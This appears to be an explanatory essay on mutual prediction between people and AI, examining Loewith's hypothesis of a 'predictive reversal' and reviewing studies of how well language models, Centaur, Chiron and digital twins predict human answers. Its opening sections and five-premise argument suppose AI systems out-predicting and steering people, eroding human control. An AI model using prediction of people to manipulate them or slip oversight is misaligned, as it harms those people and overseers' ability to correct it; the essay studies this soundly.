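# Could AI Predict People Better Than People Predict AI, and What Would That Mean for Control?

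## The claim that AI could out-predict us

Mutual prediction occurs when two parties each form expectations about what the other will think or do. Two chess players do this, as do a rider and a horse, and people now do it with software too. A phone keyboard, for example, predicts the next word as its owner types. Within a few weeks, the owner has learned which misspellings the keyboard will correct and no longer bothers to type those words properly.

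Chloe Loewith (2025) argues in *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution* that AI could come to foresee what we think, believe, feel and plan more accurately than we foresee what it will do. People have generally understood the animals, plants and tools around them better than those understood people, and Loewith argues that AI could be the first exception. AI would not have to read anyone perfectly for this to happen. It would not even have to get better at reading people, if people got worse at foreseeing what AI will do. Foreseeing another party's behaviour is often a step towards steering it, so such a shift might make it harder for people to keep control of AI, meaning the ability to notice when it is departing from what they want and to change its course.

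### Language models and theory of mind

The claim has force today because of language models, which are programs that take a stretch of text and estimate how probable each possible next word is, written P(next word | all the words so far). Engineers build one by running a large network of adjustable numbers over an enormous body of human writing and repeatedly adjusting the numbers so that the actual next word gets a higher probability. To generate text, software picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

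Phone keyboards use a simpler form of the prediction these systems do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, now Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, led a team that began building next-word prediction for Google's keyboard in 2015. In the *Introduction* to his book *What Is Intelligence?*, available on Antikythera's site, he treats autocomplete as a small case of the general problem of predicting sequences.

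Learning to predict text can involve learning about people, because what people write depends on what they believe and want. Suppose a character in a story hides a letter in a drawer and her brother moves it while she is out. To predict the next sentence when she comes home, it helps to know where she thinks the letter is. Agüera y Arcas (2025) argues that training on stories and conversations therefore teaches a model about the people exchanging the words and their internal states, as well as about grammar. For a chatbot, a useful reply also depends on what the user expects the assistant to know. This argument is about what the task demands, and experiments are needed to test how well a particular model meets those demands.

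Psychologists call this skill theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want, feel or intend, and to predict their behaviour from that. *Inferences about Others and Their Mental States* (Huettig, 2025) gives "mind reading" and "mentalizing" as other names for it. The word "theory" fits one account of how the skill works, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory*. On this account, we can't see beliefs, so we infer them as hidden causes of what we can see, much as scientists infer causes they cannot observe.

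The classic test of the skill, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith popularised in 1985, uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. Agüera y Arcas describes it in *Other Minds*, a chapter on Antikythera's site. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. Even very young children can say where the marble is now and where it was at first. But until some age between two and a half and four, they tend to say that Sally will look in Anne's box, because they answer from what they know rather than what Sally knows. Adults handle much deeper nesting with little effort. A reader of *Jane Eyre* keeps track of what Jane believes Mr Rochester thinks about her, and of what Charlotte Brontë wants the reader to make of that.

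### Loewith's hypothesis and its history

Loewith's paper appeared in the journal of Antikythera, a research programme on the philosophy of computation. Antikythera's *Cognitive Infrastructures* (2024) lists the paper among the projects of a four-week studio in London. The paper starts from ecology, where species that share a niche depend on one another to different degrees and their relations may be symbiotic, predatory or competitive. Loewith hypothesises that mutual prediction is a defining factor in which kind of relation forms, how power divides within it, and how stable it is.

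*Portia* jumping spiders show why someone might believe that AI could out-predict us. They eat other spiders, some of them twice their size. Agüera y Arcas describes how a *Portia* strums its victim's web to imitate a trapped insect, and learns by trial and error which signals draw the right response from each species. A *Portia* that can predict its prey's reaction can bring that reaction about, but if it misjudges, it may be eaten.

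In such arrangements, people have mostly predicted the other party better than it predicted them. Loewith's paper calls this human predictive advantage, and its examples are the animals we domesticate, the plants we eat and the tools we create. Antikythera's introduction to the paper gives wheat as an extreme case. A farmer can predict roughly when a field will ripen, while wheat has no mind, so it can't predict the farmer at all.

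The worse predictor has sometimes done well out of these relations too. Antikythera's introduction raises the question of how wheat has shaped human evolution in return, which it could do without predicting anything. Pets are a harder case for the hypothesis. In *Ourselves*, another chapter on Antikythera's site, Agüera y Arcas points out that dogs and cats use their ability to read people to get food, shelter and even veterinary research, and that they live longer and in far greater numbers than their wild cousins. A spaniel doesn't predict its owner better than its owner predicts it, but it predicts well enough on the few matters that concern it. History therefore supports Loewith's claim about who has been the better predictor more firmly than it supports the idea that the better predictor decides the terms of the relationship.

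People can predict what a computer will do partly because designers worked to make it predictable. Antikythera's *AGENTWORLD Brief* notes that it proved easier to build interfaces that match human thinking than to teach people how computers work. The folders and waste bin on a screen, for example, are a fiction that lets users predict the machine without understanding it. The brief also notes that grey parrots have learned much more human language than any person has learned of theirs, although people are likely far more intelligent. Adapting to the other side's way of thinking therefore doesn't reliably show that a side is cleverer or weaker.

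Loewith describes two ways the human advantage might end. In predictive equilibrium, each side predicts the other about equally well. In a predictive reversal, which Loewith also calls out-prediction, AI systems come to predict people better than people predict AI. Antikythera's introduction describes the second possibility more starkly, as a future in which people become mainly "the observed, modeled, and guided."

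### The map of who predicts whom

To compare cases, Loewith grades prediction on a single scale and uses it for both axes of a map, one for how well people predict an AI system and the other for how well the system predicts people. The scale runs from rules-based prediction ("if this, then that") to a speculative capacity for mindreading. Since psychologists use "mind reading" for an ordinary skill that most five-year-olds have, the top grade presumably means something stronger. The map covers past, present and imagined future relations between people and AI. On its diagonal, the two sides predict each other equally well, and any lasting distance from the diagonal, in either direction, is a predictive imbalance.

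Three familiar systems can illustrate how the map works. These placements are illustrations and not Loewith's own.

A programmable thermostat works from a single rule about its owner, that she wants the house at 20 degrees from seven in the morning. She also needs only a rule to predict the thermostat, so both use the simplest kind of prediction. But her predictions are far more accurate, because she is almost never wrong about the thermostat, while its rule fails every time she goes on holiday. Even in this simplest case, whether the two count as equal predictors depends on whether one scores predictions by kind or by accuracy.

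A dating app may well predict which profiles a user will favour better than the user can predict which profiles it will show. The app can learn a user's likely preferences from a very large number of past choices, while the user has at most a vague idea of why one face appears before another. Antikythera's introduction mentions Tinder as a system that subtly shapes behaviour and desires, but the app doesn't predict most of what its users will do in a day.

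A conversation with a chatbot lies nearer the middle. The user expects the chatbot to behave somewhat like a helpful person, and revises that expectation when it does something odd. The chatbot has to infer from a few lines of text what the user wants and already knows. Both sides are using something like theory of mind, and the dispute is essentially about which side of the diagonal the pair belongs on.

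Loewith suggests that such cases point to possible sources of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what people want from it. Errors on either axis could contribute, because a system may misread people and act on wishes they do not have, or people may misread a system and give it tasks that it carries out in ways they would not have approved.

### Prediction as intelligence, and prediction as a loop

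The work closest to Loewith's emphasis on prediction is that of Agüera y Arcas. He lectured at the same London studio and, according to Antikythera, sits on the journal's editorial board, so the two should probably not count as independent support for each other. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports his view that intelligence is the ability to predict and influence the future. In *Ourselves* he goes further and calls intelligence "autoregressive prediction all the way down". An autoregressive predictor uses each guess as input for the next, as a language model does when it writes.

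If that is right, a machine that becomes more intelligent becomes a better predictor more or less by definition, and people are among the things it will predict. But this doesn't show that better prediction leads to power, because the definition already includes "influence". Agüera y Arcas gives part of the explanation in an interview with the Poggio Lab, where he says that the point of a brain is to predict different possible futures conditional on one's own actions, and then to pick the better one. A plain forecast estimates P(future | past), but an agent that wants to steer the future needs P(future | past, my action). For example, a shop can use a plain forecast of what a customer will buy to decide how much stock to order. If it can also forecast what she will buy when shown a certain advertisement, it can change what she buys.

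*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) approaches the same topic through recommender systems, the software that selects which videos, products or posts a person sees. It defines coevolution as a process in which people and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. The central mechanism is a feedback loop in which users' choices produce data, developers train models on the data, and the models' recommendations then shape what users prefer next. The paper describes this loop as understudied and potentially endless.

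The loop makes Loewith's comparison harder to carry out. Suppose a music service predicts a listener's choices better this year than last. It may have learned more about her taste, or its recommendations may have narrowed her taste to what it predicts well. Its accuracy would rise in both cases. Each side can also influence the other when neither predicts the other particularly well, so coevolution in this sense does not depend on AI becoming the better predictor.

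### The argument in five premises

Loewith presents a hypothesis and a map. The reconstruction below lays out the worry about control as an argument, which makes it easier to test. Its wording and numbering do not come from Loewith.

1. People are predictable from evidence that machines can get.
2. AI is becoming good at using that evidence.
3. People's ability to predict AI will not keep pace.
4. Strategic interaction, in which each side acts on its expectations about the other, does not restore the balance by itself.
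5. The better predictor gains control.

Together, the first three premises imply a reversal, in which AI predicts people better than people predict AI. The fourth rules out one way of avoiding the reversal, and the fifth makes it a problem. Each premise could be false independently of the others, with different results. The reversal may not happen if people turn out to be hard to predict, or it could happen but change less than expected because prediction brings little control.

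People are predictable from available evidence only if enough of what they do depends on stable things such as habit, circumstance and character, and those things leave traces in text, clicks, purchases or movements. Even a powerful predictor cannot use a cause that leaves no trace. Agüera y Arcas gives a reason for doubt in *Other Minds*, which is that a lifetime of learning makes each person more complex on the inside, and a stranger can see none of that complexity. People are more likely to be predictable to a system that has years of their messages than to one that has no earlier record of them.

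The claim that AI is becoming good at using the evidence holds only if AI systems can identify how one person differs from another, even in new situations. Correct guesses about people in general are not enough. Most people will say yes if asked whether they like holidays, so a program that predicts "yes" for everybody will usually be right without distinguishing one person from another.

People can do things to an AI system that no system can do to them, which is a serious objection to the premise that people will not keep pace. They can copy it, run it a thousand times on the same input, examine its internal numbers, and train it to behave more regularly. The history of screens and folders also shows that designers can deliberately make a machine easier to predict. The premise may look like the safest of the five because AI systems are growing more complex and human brains are not, but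 it holds only if these advantages fall short or developers fail to use them. A friendly interface is not enough to refute it, because a system can be predictable in ordinary use and surprising when the stakes or circumstances change.

People who know that something is predicting them can respond, which complicates the premise about strategic interaction. Agüera y Arcas lists three ways for any creature to stay unpredictable: act partly at random, keep learning, or model the one who is modelling it. Acting at random is the biggest problem for the premise, since it takes no great intelligence. A cockroach startled by a puff of air runs off in one of several preferred directions, chosen at random, so a cleverer predator gains little from having studied it. Modelling the modeller requires, by his rough estimate, being at least as smart as the other party, which people could not count on after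 a reversal. The premise therefore depends on how often people can sensibly act at random. A goalkeeper can dive left or right at random, but someone choosing a doctor or a mortgage cannot sensibly do the same, and may not know that there is an opponent.

The argument depends most on its last premise, that the better predictor gains control. Agüera y Arcas comes close to endorsing it when he writes that, between adversaries, being perfectly predictable is equivalent to being cornered. He thinks it is bad even between partners, because a partner whose every move the others can foresee contributes nothing they don't already have. But both remarks concern perfect predictability, and a reversal requires only that one side predict better than the other. His own account of AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, counts against the premise.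 AlphaGo searched for strong moves on the assumption that its opponent would also play well, and didn't try to model his psychology. Go is a special case, because both players see the whole board, but it shows that a machine can beat a person without out-predicting that person in Loewith's sense.

A predictor gains control only if it can also act on its predictions and has a goal. At present, the means of acting and the goal often belong to a company rather than to its software. When a dating app steers its users, for example, the app makes the predictions, but its owners decide what it should aim for.

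## What it means to predict someone better

The argument for a reversal depends on AI becoming the better predictor, but people use that phrase for three comparisons. They may compare AI with human judges at predicting people, how well AI predicts people with how well people predict AI, or AI's prediction of one person with her own forecast of what she will do. Only the second comparison can show a reversal, because Loewith defines out-prediction by what each side can foresee about the other.

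### Beating human judges and beating self-forecasts

Statistical formulas began to outperform human judges long before language models existed. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared formulas with human experts who had the same information and argued that the experts were usually less accurate. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes later reviews that agree, including one across psychology, medicine, forensics and finance that found a small advantage for the formulas (d = 0.12, meaning the two averages differed by 0.12 standard deviations). But people could still predict the formulas better than the formulas could predict people. Anyone with a formula and a pencil can work out exactly what it will predict, while the formulas predicted people only slightly better than the experts did.

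The same is true of predicting acts with money at stake. Contestants on the television show *Golden Balls* talk to each other and then secretly choose whether to cooperate. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy found that viewers who watched these conversations predicted the choices poorly, and that algorithms did significantly better. Their result does not show how well the viewers could have predicted the algorithms.

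Beating a person's own forecast may be a low bar. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that people forecast their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own. Vazire and Mehl, in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, documented people's strong belief that they know themselves best, and argue that others may know a person just as well. A woman may see before her husband does that he will give up running by March, and he may be equally good at foreseeing her lapses. Each would then beat the other's self-forecast without either being the better predictor.

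### Targets, levels and horizons

A prediction about a person can be about an act, a survey answer, a plan, a belief or a passing thought, and some of these are much easier to check than others. Acts, such as buying a car, leave a record, and so do survey answers. Researchers have to infer beliefs from what people do and say, and a passing thought usually leaves no trace unless someone interrupts the thinker to ask. A predictor can also be right about what someone says or plans but wrong about what they do, because people don't always follow through. Survey answers are the easiest to collect, so most of the evidence is about them, but predicting them well is only weak evidence that AI can predict the rest.

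Predicting a population is also different from predicting one person. An insurer can estimate how many of its customers will crash this year without knowing which ones. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, had 555 Americans rate how appropriate various behaviours are in various places, such as laughing at a job interview. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 then estimated the average rating for each of the 555 combinations. Its estimates were closer to the averages than any single participant's ratings were. However, the participants were giving their own ratings, not guessing the average. Strimling and colleagues reply that such a rating is already a person's estimate of a shared norm, which is reasonable, but people trying to guess the average might still have done better. The result concerns what Americans think on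 average, so it doesn't show that GPT-4.5 could predict what a particular American thinks.

Accuracy also depends on how far ahead one is predicting. A music service may be able to predict a listener's next song but not whether she will emigrate within ten years. Long-range predictions may not make sense for AI models. GPT-4.5 was among the best models in early 2025, but OpenAI retired it that summer, so a prediction about what it would do a decade later could be neither right nor wrong.

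### A worked example

Suppose a survey question has two answers, A and B, and 60% of people choose A. When researchers ask the same people again two weeks later, 80% give the same answer as before. A model given some information about each person predicts the original answers correctly 68% of the time.

The model's accuracy is 68%. The base rate, which a program would score by guessing A for everyone, is 60%. Retest agreement, the share of people who repeat their answer, is 80%. Normalised accuracy divides accuracy by retest agreement, so the model scores 68/80, or 85%. That figure overstates how well the model predicts individuals, because always guessing A scores 60/80, or 75%, without using any information about them. If 80% is the most a predictor could achieve, the model has covered 8 of the 20 points between the base rate and that limit, or 40%.

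| Measure | Always guessing A | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 68% |
| Normalised accuracy | 75% | 85% |
| Share of the distance from 60% to 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Correlation with people's answers | none | about 0.33 |

Papers often report the more flattering measure. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites an earlier finding that AI agents built from interviews reached 85% of people's own consistency on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for that survey close to those in the example: 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer, 69.4% for a model with an interview transcript, and 79.5% for retest agreement. The model's normalised accuracy is therefore 87%, but it covered only half of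 the distance between guessing the most common answer and retest agreement.

Correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the real answers. It runs from 0, for no relation, to 1, for a perfect one, and is negative when the predictions tend to go the wrong way. Always guessing A gives no correlation, because the guess never varies. The table's figure of 0.33 assumes that the model, like the people, chooses A 60% of the time. A model can have a perfect correlation without ever being right, for example if it rates everyone's happiness exactly one point too high. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also separates correlation across people, such as predicting that Ann likes jazz more than Ben does, from correlation within one person's answers, such as predicting that Ann likes jazz more than opera.

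Random guessing can score well on some measures of accuracy. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), language models that answered on behalf of real people had an average accuracy of 0.748, while random answers scored 0.629.

Measuring the distance covered is an established idea. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define a theory's completeness as

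(error of a naive guess − error of the theory) / (error of a naive guess − smallest achievable error).

An accuracy of 55% would be a striking success for predicting stock movements from past returns and a dismal failure for predicting the motion of the Earth. The smallest achievable error also depends on what information the predictor has. A well-known theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete in one test, meaning that it captured nearly everything one could predict from the gamble alone. But it gave the same prediction for everybody who faced a given gamble, so it captured nothing about how one gambler differs from another.

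### Why retest agreement is not a true ceiling

Retest agreement measures how closely people match their own earlier answers when asked again. A model could match those earlier answers more closely, because people's second answers contain errors of their own that a good prediction can avoid.

Suppose everyone in the example has a stable answer but gives the opposite one with probability *p*, independently each time. Two answers agree if both match the stable answer or both are flipped, so (1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.8, and *p* is about 0.11. A predictor given everyone's stable answer would therefore be right about 89% of the time. With 89% as the limit, the model has covered 8 of 29 points, or about 28% of the distance rather than 40%.

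The true limit depends on why people are inconsistent. If 60% of people always give the same answer and the other 40% answer at random each time, as if tossing a coin, retest agreement is still 80%, but now no predictor can beat 80%, because nobody can foresee the random answers. If people really changed their minds during the fortnight, a predictor could in principle get every original answer right. The retest figure alone doesn't show which case applies.

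In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) had 30 people in their twenties rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5. A language model interviewed them about their taste, and the system used the interviews and 255 of each person's ratings to predict the other 45. Its predictions were off by 0.55 points on average. When people rated photographs again, their new ratings differed from their first ones by more than that. Other participants, who made predictions from the same ratings and notes from the interviews, had the largest errors. The sample was small, and people rated photographs again rather than forecasting their own ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that the system predicted people better than they could predict themselves.

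### How much data a prediction is worth

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, compare a language model's predictions with those of a statistical method trained on data, instead of with people's predictions. Their "equivalent sample size" is the smallest number of real cases from which an ordinary statistical method could learn to predict at least as well as the language model. They measure the language model's average error, then train the statistical method on larger and larger samples until its average error falls to the same level.

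They tried this on the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American families since 1968. They gave GPT-4 a short description of each respondent (for example, a 37-year-old married engineer in Tennessee with one child) and asked it to predict a fact about that person. The table gives lower bounds at 95% confidence, shown as a range because they used two statistical methods.

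| What GPT-4 predicted | Equivalent sample size, at least |
|---|---|
| Home ownership | 590 to 676 people |
| Drinking | 41 to 59 people |
| Hourly wage | 17 to 20 people |
| Smoking | 1 person |

GPT-4 predicted home ownership and smoking with similar accuracy, and was wrong about 24% and 23% of the time. Yet its home-ownership predictions were worth hundreds of cases and its smoking predictions essentially none, presumably because most respondents don't smoke and a method can score well by guessing that nobody does. GPT-4 is now an old model, and these figures would change with a different model, prompt or statistical method. It should remain true, though, that a single accuracy figure cannot show how much a model knows about people.

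### Predicting, simulating and explaining

Predicting people means getting their answers or actions right, while simulating them means producing behaviour with the same pattern as theirs, including the disagreements and mistakes. In the worked example, someone who knows nothing about a hundred strangers does best by guessing A for all of them, and will be right about 60 times. This is a poor simulation, because about 40 of them would choose B. A better simulation would assign 60 As and 40 Bs at random, but only about 52 of those guesses would match the person's actual answer.

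This trade-off shows up in real models. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) ran nine published experiments on business decisions with language models in place of the human participants. The models often reproduced the original effects, but their answers frequently did not vary as people's did. Centaur, a language model trained on choices from psychology experiments, also predicts people better than it simulates them. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), models that get better at predicting words at first resemble human readers more closely, but past a certain point resemble them less.

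Explaining people means knowing why they act as they do. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) warns that agreement between a model's choices and people's does not by itself show that the same process produced them. The distinction matters most in unfamiliar situations. In *Predicting human behaviour*, the psychologist Tom Stafford reports an argument by the researcher Dokyun Lee that language models capture patterns in people's past behaviour but not the causes, and so have no basis for predicting what people will do in new circumstances. Newton's laws, by contrast, work for both a kicked ball and a rocket. Stafford largely agrees. The argument is a good reason to test models in new situations, but it doesn't settle how well they will do, because learning enough patterns might involve learning some of the causes. Only prediction bears directly on the question of a reversal, and a system could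 out-predict people without being able to imitate a crowd or explain why anyone acts as they do.

### Putting people and AI on one scale

Finding out whether AI predicts people better than people predict AI requires comparing two scores, but researchers usually measure them in different ways. Studies of predicting people tend to count correct answers, while studies of predicting AI often score estimates of how frequently a system will behave in some way. In *Strangers to Themselves*, for example, Blandfort (2026) measured how language models behaved under different conditions in nine tests and asked the models to predict their own rates. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04, and rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items. Researchers could ask people to predict the same rates, but a correlation with those rates can't be converted into an accuracy on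 survey answers.

Two predictors can be equally accurate but differ in skill. Suppose that people also predict an AI system's answers correctly 68% of the time, against a base rate of 60%, but that the system always repeats its answers because its developer has switched off the randomness in its choice of words. The two sides are equally accurate, but people have covered only 8 of the 40 points between the base rate and perfect prediction, or 20%, while AI has covered 40% of the distance between the base rate and people's retest agreement. The share of the distance covered is the better guide to skill. Raw accuracy may matter more for power, because someone who acts on a wrong prediction suffers the consequences whatever caused the error.

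A fair test of equilibrium would give both sides the same task and fix the measure in advance. Researchers could have two hundred people and an AI system answer the same hundred practical dilemmas twice, two weeks apart. The system would see thirty of each person's answers and predict the rest, and each person would do the same for the system. Some dilemmas should be unlike any that either side is likely to have seen. The researchers would need to report the base rate and retest agreement for both sides alongside their accuracy.

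The predictions would also have to stay hidden until everyone had finished. In an experiment with 201 people, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) found that people changed their choices after seeing what an AI had predicted in earlier rounds. The AI could become more accurate as a result, even though it never updated its predictions.

In comparing how well people and AI predict each other, the hardest decision would be whom to count as "people". An engineer with full access to the system should predict it better than a customer who has only chatted with it. Denying engineers that access would make the comparison more equal, but it would understate how well people can predict AI in practice.

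## How well AI predicts people's answers and choices

Most of the evidence on how well AI predicts people comes from psychology experiments and surveys, because they record exactly what each person chose or answered. In these studies, AI usually predicts individuals better than chance, but detailed information about a person often improves its predictions less than one might expect. It is generally better at predicting how groups will respond, although it tends to exaggerate the differences between groups.

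### Choices in psychology experiments

Centaur, the model trained on choices from psychology experiments, came out in 2025. Its developers took Llama, an open language model from Meta, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They wrote out each experiment as text, including the instructions and what the participant saw and chose in every round. In one experiment, participants see trees with more or fewer leaves and branches, and learn by trial and error which kinds grow well in which garden. Centaur uses a participant's earlier decisions and their results to estimate the probability that she will plant the next tree.

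The developers scored Centaur by the probability it gave to what each person actually did. The penalty for each choice is −ln P(actual choice), which is 0.22 if the model gave that choice a probability of 80% and 0.69 if it gave it 50%. A confident mistake gets a much larger penalty, such as 3.00 if the model gave the actual choice only 5%.

By this measure, Centaur predicted the behaviour of people outside its training data better than plain Llama did, and better than the mathematical models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. It also predicted behaviour well when the experiments changed. One test replaced a story about spaceship travel with one about magic carpets but kept the underlying choices the same. Another used logical reasoning problems, which the developers had deliberately left out of the training data. But the data contained little about participants'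 ages, personalities or circumstances, so Centaur bases its predictions about a person mostly on what that person has already done in the same experiment. The participants also came largely from rich Western countries.

Critics doubt that Centaur's accuracy comes from understanding what participants are doing. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which it matched people best and changed its input. Each time, they either deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to always choose J, or deleted everything except the participant's sequence of choices. Without the instructions, or with the false ones, Centaur still predicted people better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks. With only the sequence of choices, it did so on two. However, its predictions got significantly worse after every change, so it had made some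 use of the removed text.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns, such as whether a participant tends to repeat a choice or to switch. This is a serious objection to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it matters less for prediction. If someone has pressed the same key eight times in a row, it is reasonable to predict that they will press it again, whatever the instructions were. The false instruction to choose J is also a strange test, because the participants' choices of other keys, which were visible to the predictor, were good evidence that the instruction should be ignored. Such patterns would help less in a new situation, where the instructions could be the best guide to what people will do.

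Centaur also benefits from seeing what a person did in every earlier round. In *Pay What LLM Wants*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of information helps, using data on 522 South Koreans in their thirties. The participants had said whether they would go to a concert and an art exhibition, and how much they would pay if they could name their own price. Three language models received each person's answers to 65 questions about background and tastes, and then answered as that person. In one version of the test, each model's own earlier answers stayed in the conversation, and in the other, the researchers replaced them with the person's real answers.

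When GPT-4o could see the real answers, its accuracy in predicting whether people would go to the concert at a price of their choosing rose from 57% to 71%. Exact sums were much harder to predict. Even with this help, the three models got the concert price right only 16% to 34% of the time, and each got every answer right for fewer than 5% of the people. Small errors can build up when a model has to continue from its own guesses, which is probably one reason Centaur is better at predicting a person's next choice than at producing a realistic series of choices by itself.

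### Answers from a person's records

A newer model, Chiron, starts with more information about each person. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained it to read a person's questionnaire answers, essays or social media posts and predict other answers that the researchers had withheld. For example, given someone's views on family and work, it might have to predict whether she thinks cheating on taxes is ever justifiable.

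They tested Chiron in 29 domains, mostly personality tests or attitude surveys. They compared it with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the open model they had built it from, and with three leading general models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The scores below are the share of withheld answers that each model got exactly right.

| Test | Chiron | The four other models |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 domains | 50.4% | 38.2% to 41.8% |
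| New people in 25 domains that Chiron had trained on | 52.2% | 38.9% to 42.5% |
| Four domains that Chiron had not trained on | 39.1% | 31.2% to 37.0% |

Chiron came first in 28 of the 29 domains. It led the best rival by about 10 points in the domains it had trained on but by only 2 points in the other four, so most of its advantage seems to come from training on similar questions. Those four domains were personality and career-interest questionnaires, which are a fairly easy test of whether it can predict people in new situations.

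The extra training raised Qwen's score by about 12 points, from 38.2%. It taught the model to estimate 109 psychological traits from a person's records, to predict the withheld answers, and to reproduce how widely a group's answers vary. To illustrate the change, Ye and colleagues invented a person whose habits become more organised in four steps. They asked both models to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much this person would enjoy maintaining employee records. Chiron's estimate rose gradually, from 2.3 to 2.9, 3.6 and 4.4. Without the extra training, Qwen's estimate stayed close to 1 for the first three steps and then jumped to almost 5.

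Some of Chiron's improvement may therefore come from learning how people in general use rating scales rather than from distinguishing one person from another. On a narcissism test with two options per question, and so no scale to learn, Chiron scored 76% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 75%. Chiron was compared only with language models, so the results do not show how much better it is than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers also turned off the other models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered their scores.

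### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that receives data about one real person and answers as that person would. Much of the current interest began in 2024, when Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews.

These twins did fairly well on the General Social Survey, but Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that the interviews are not public, so outsiders cannot check how much they overlapped with the test questions. If a woman explained in her interview why she opposes gun control, her survey answer about guns would be easy to predict. A later public dataset, Twin-2K-500, contains answers to over 500 questions from each of more than 2,000 Americans. Twins built from it reached a normalised accuracy of 88%, but reproduced only about half of the experimental effects that the real people showed.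 The tests also relied on well-known experiments, which may have been described in the language model's training data.

Peng and colleagues therefore invited people from that dataset to take part in 19 new studies, which asked, for example, whether they would share a particular news article or apply for a particular job. The studies had 1,784 participants and measured 164 outcomes. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, answered the same questions on each person's behalf. The researchers varied how much information it had about the person.

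| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and income | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, with no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, measured as a share of the scale. A score of 0.748 means the twins were off by about a quarter of the scale on average, or 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Twins given hundreds of answers scored only 0.002 higher than twins given 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37).

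The extra answers made the twins somewhat better at predicting who would give higher answers than others, but not at getting each answer right. Even with the full data, the average correlation between the twins' answers and people's actual answers was about as weak as the one between height and intelligence.

The extra data made so little difference largely because the twins' answers stayed close to those GPT-4.1 gave with no information about the person. On average, they differed from those answers by 0.175 of the scale and from the real person's answers by 0.252. They also varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so a test on university graduates would overstate their overall accuracy.

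Twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly where the people they represented made mistakes. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with whichever option is already selected, in a classic experiment but not in a new experiment on the same effect. Peng and colleagues think the model probably drew on published descriptions of the classic experiment. If so, any test that uses famous experiments may partly measure a model's recall of psychology research and overestimate how well it predicts people.

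InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026) reports that the study appeared in the journal Science Advances. Gupta's Science News article, *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (2026), also reports that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they represent. Peng and colleagues asked experts to predict how the twins would perform, and the experts were generally wrong, which is a small piece of evidence that people have trouble predicting AI.

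Digital twins have particular trouble with situations that the person has not discussed. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) describes HugAgent, a test that researchers at MIT and elsewhere built from interviews with 54 people. The test covers views on universal healthcare, public surveillance and denser housing. The highest accuracy in inferring a person's current beliefs was 78%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best model at predicting the same people's answers in a new hypothetical situation, with 69% accuracy. When participants answered again two weeks later, they gave the same answers 86% of the time. Dividing the model's 69% by that 86% gives a normalised accuracy of about 80%.

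The interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy in new situations from 40% to 63%. But longer interviews did not reliably help more. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model, fell from 62% to 59% as it received more rounds of interviews.

GPT-4o's results on healthcare suggest that the missing information was how much it takes to change each person's mind. When it predicted that a new situation would change someone's attitude, it was right about the direction of the change 89% of the time. It was right only 49% of the time about whether the person's attitude would change at all. The direction is often obvious without knowing the person. If a health scheme turns out to cost twice as much as expected, few people will like it more. Whether people change their minds at all depends more on the person, and an interview may not reveal how much it would take.

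### Group averages and experimental effects

Predicting a group's average answer should be easier than predicting each member's, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. They don't cancel if the model is wrong in the same direction about nearly everyone. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer differed from people's average answer by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. A researcher could estimate people's average about as well by asking ten people and averaging their answers.

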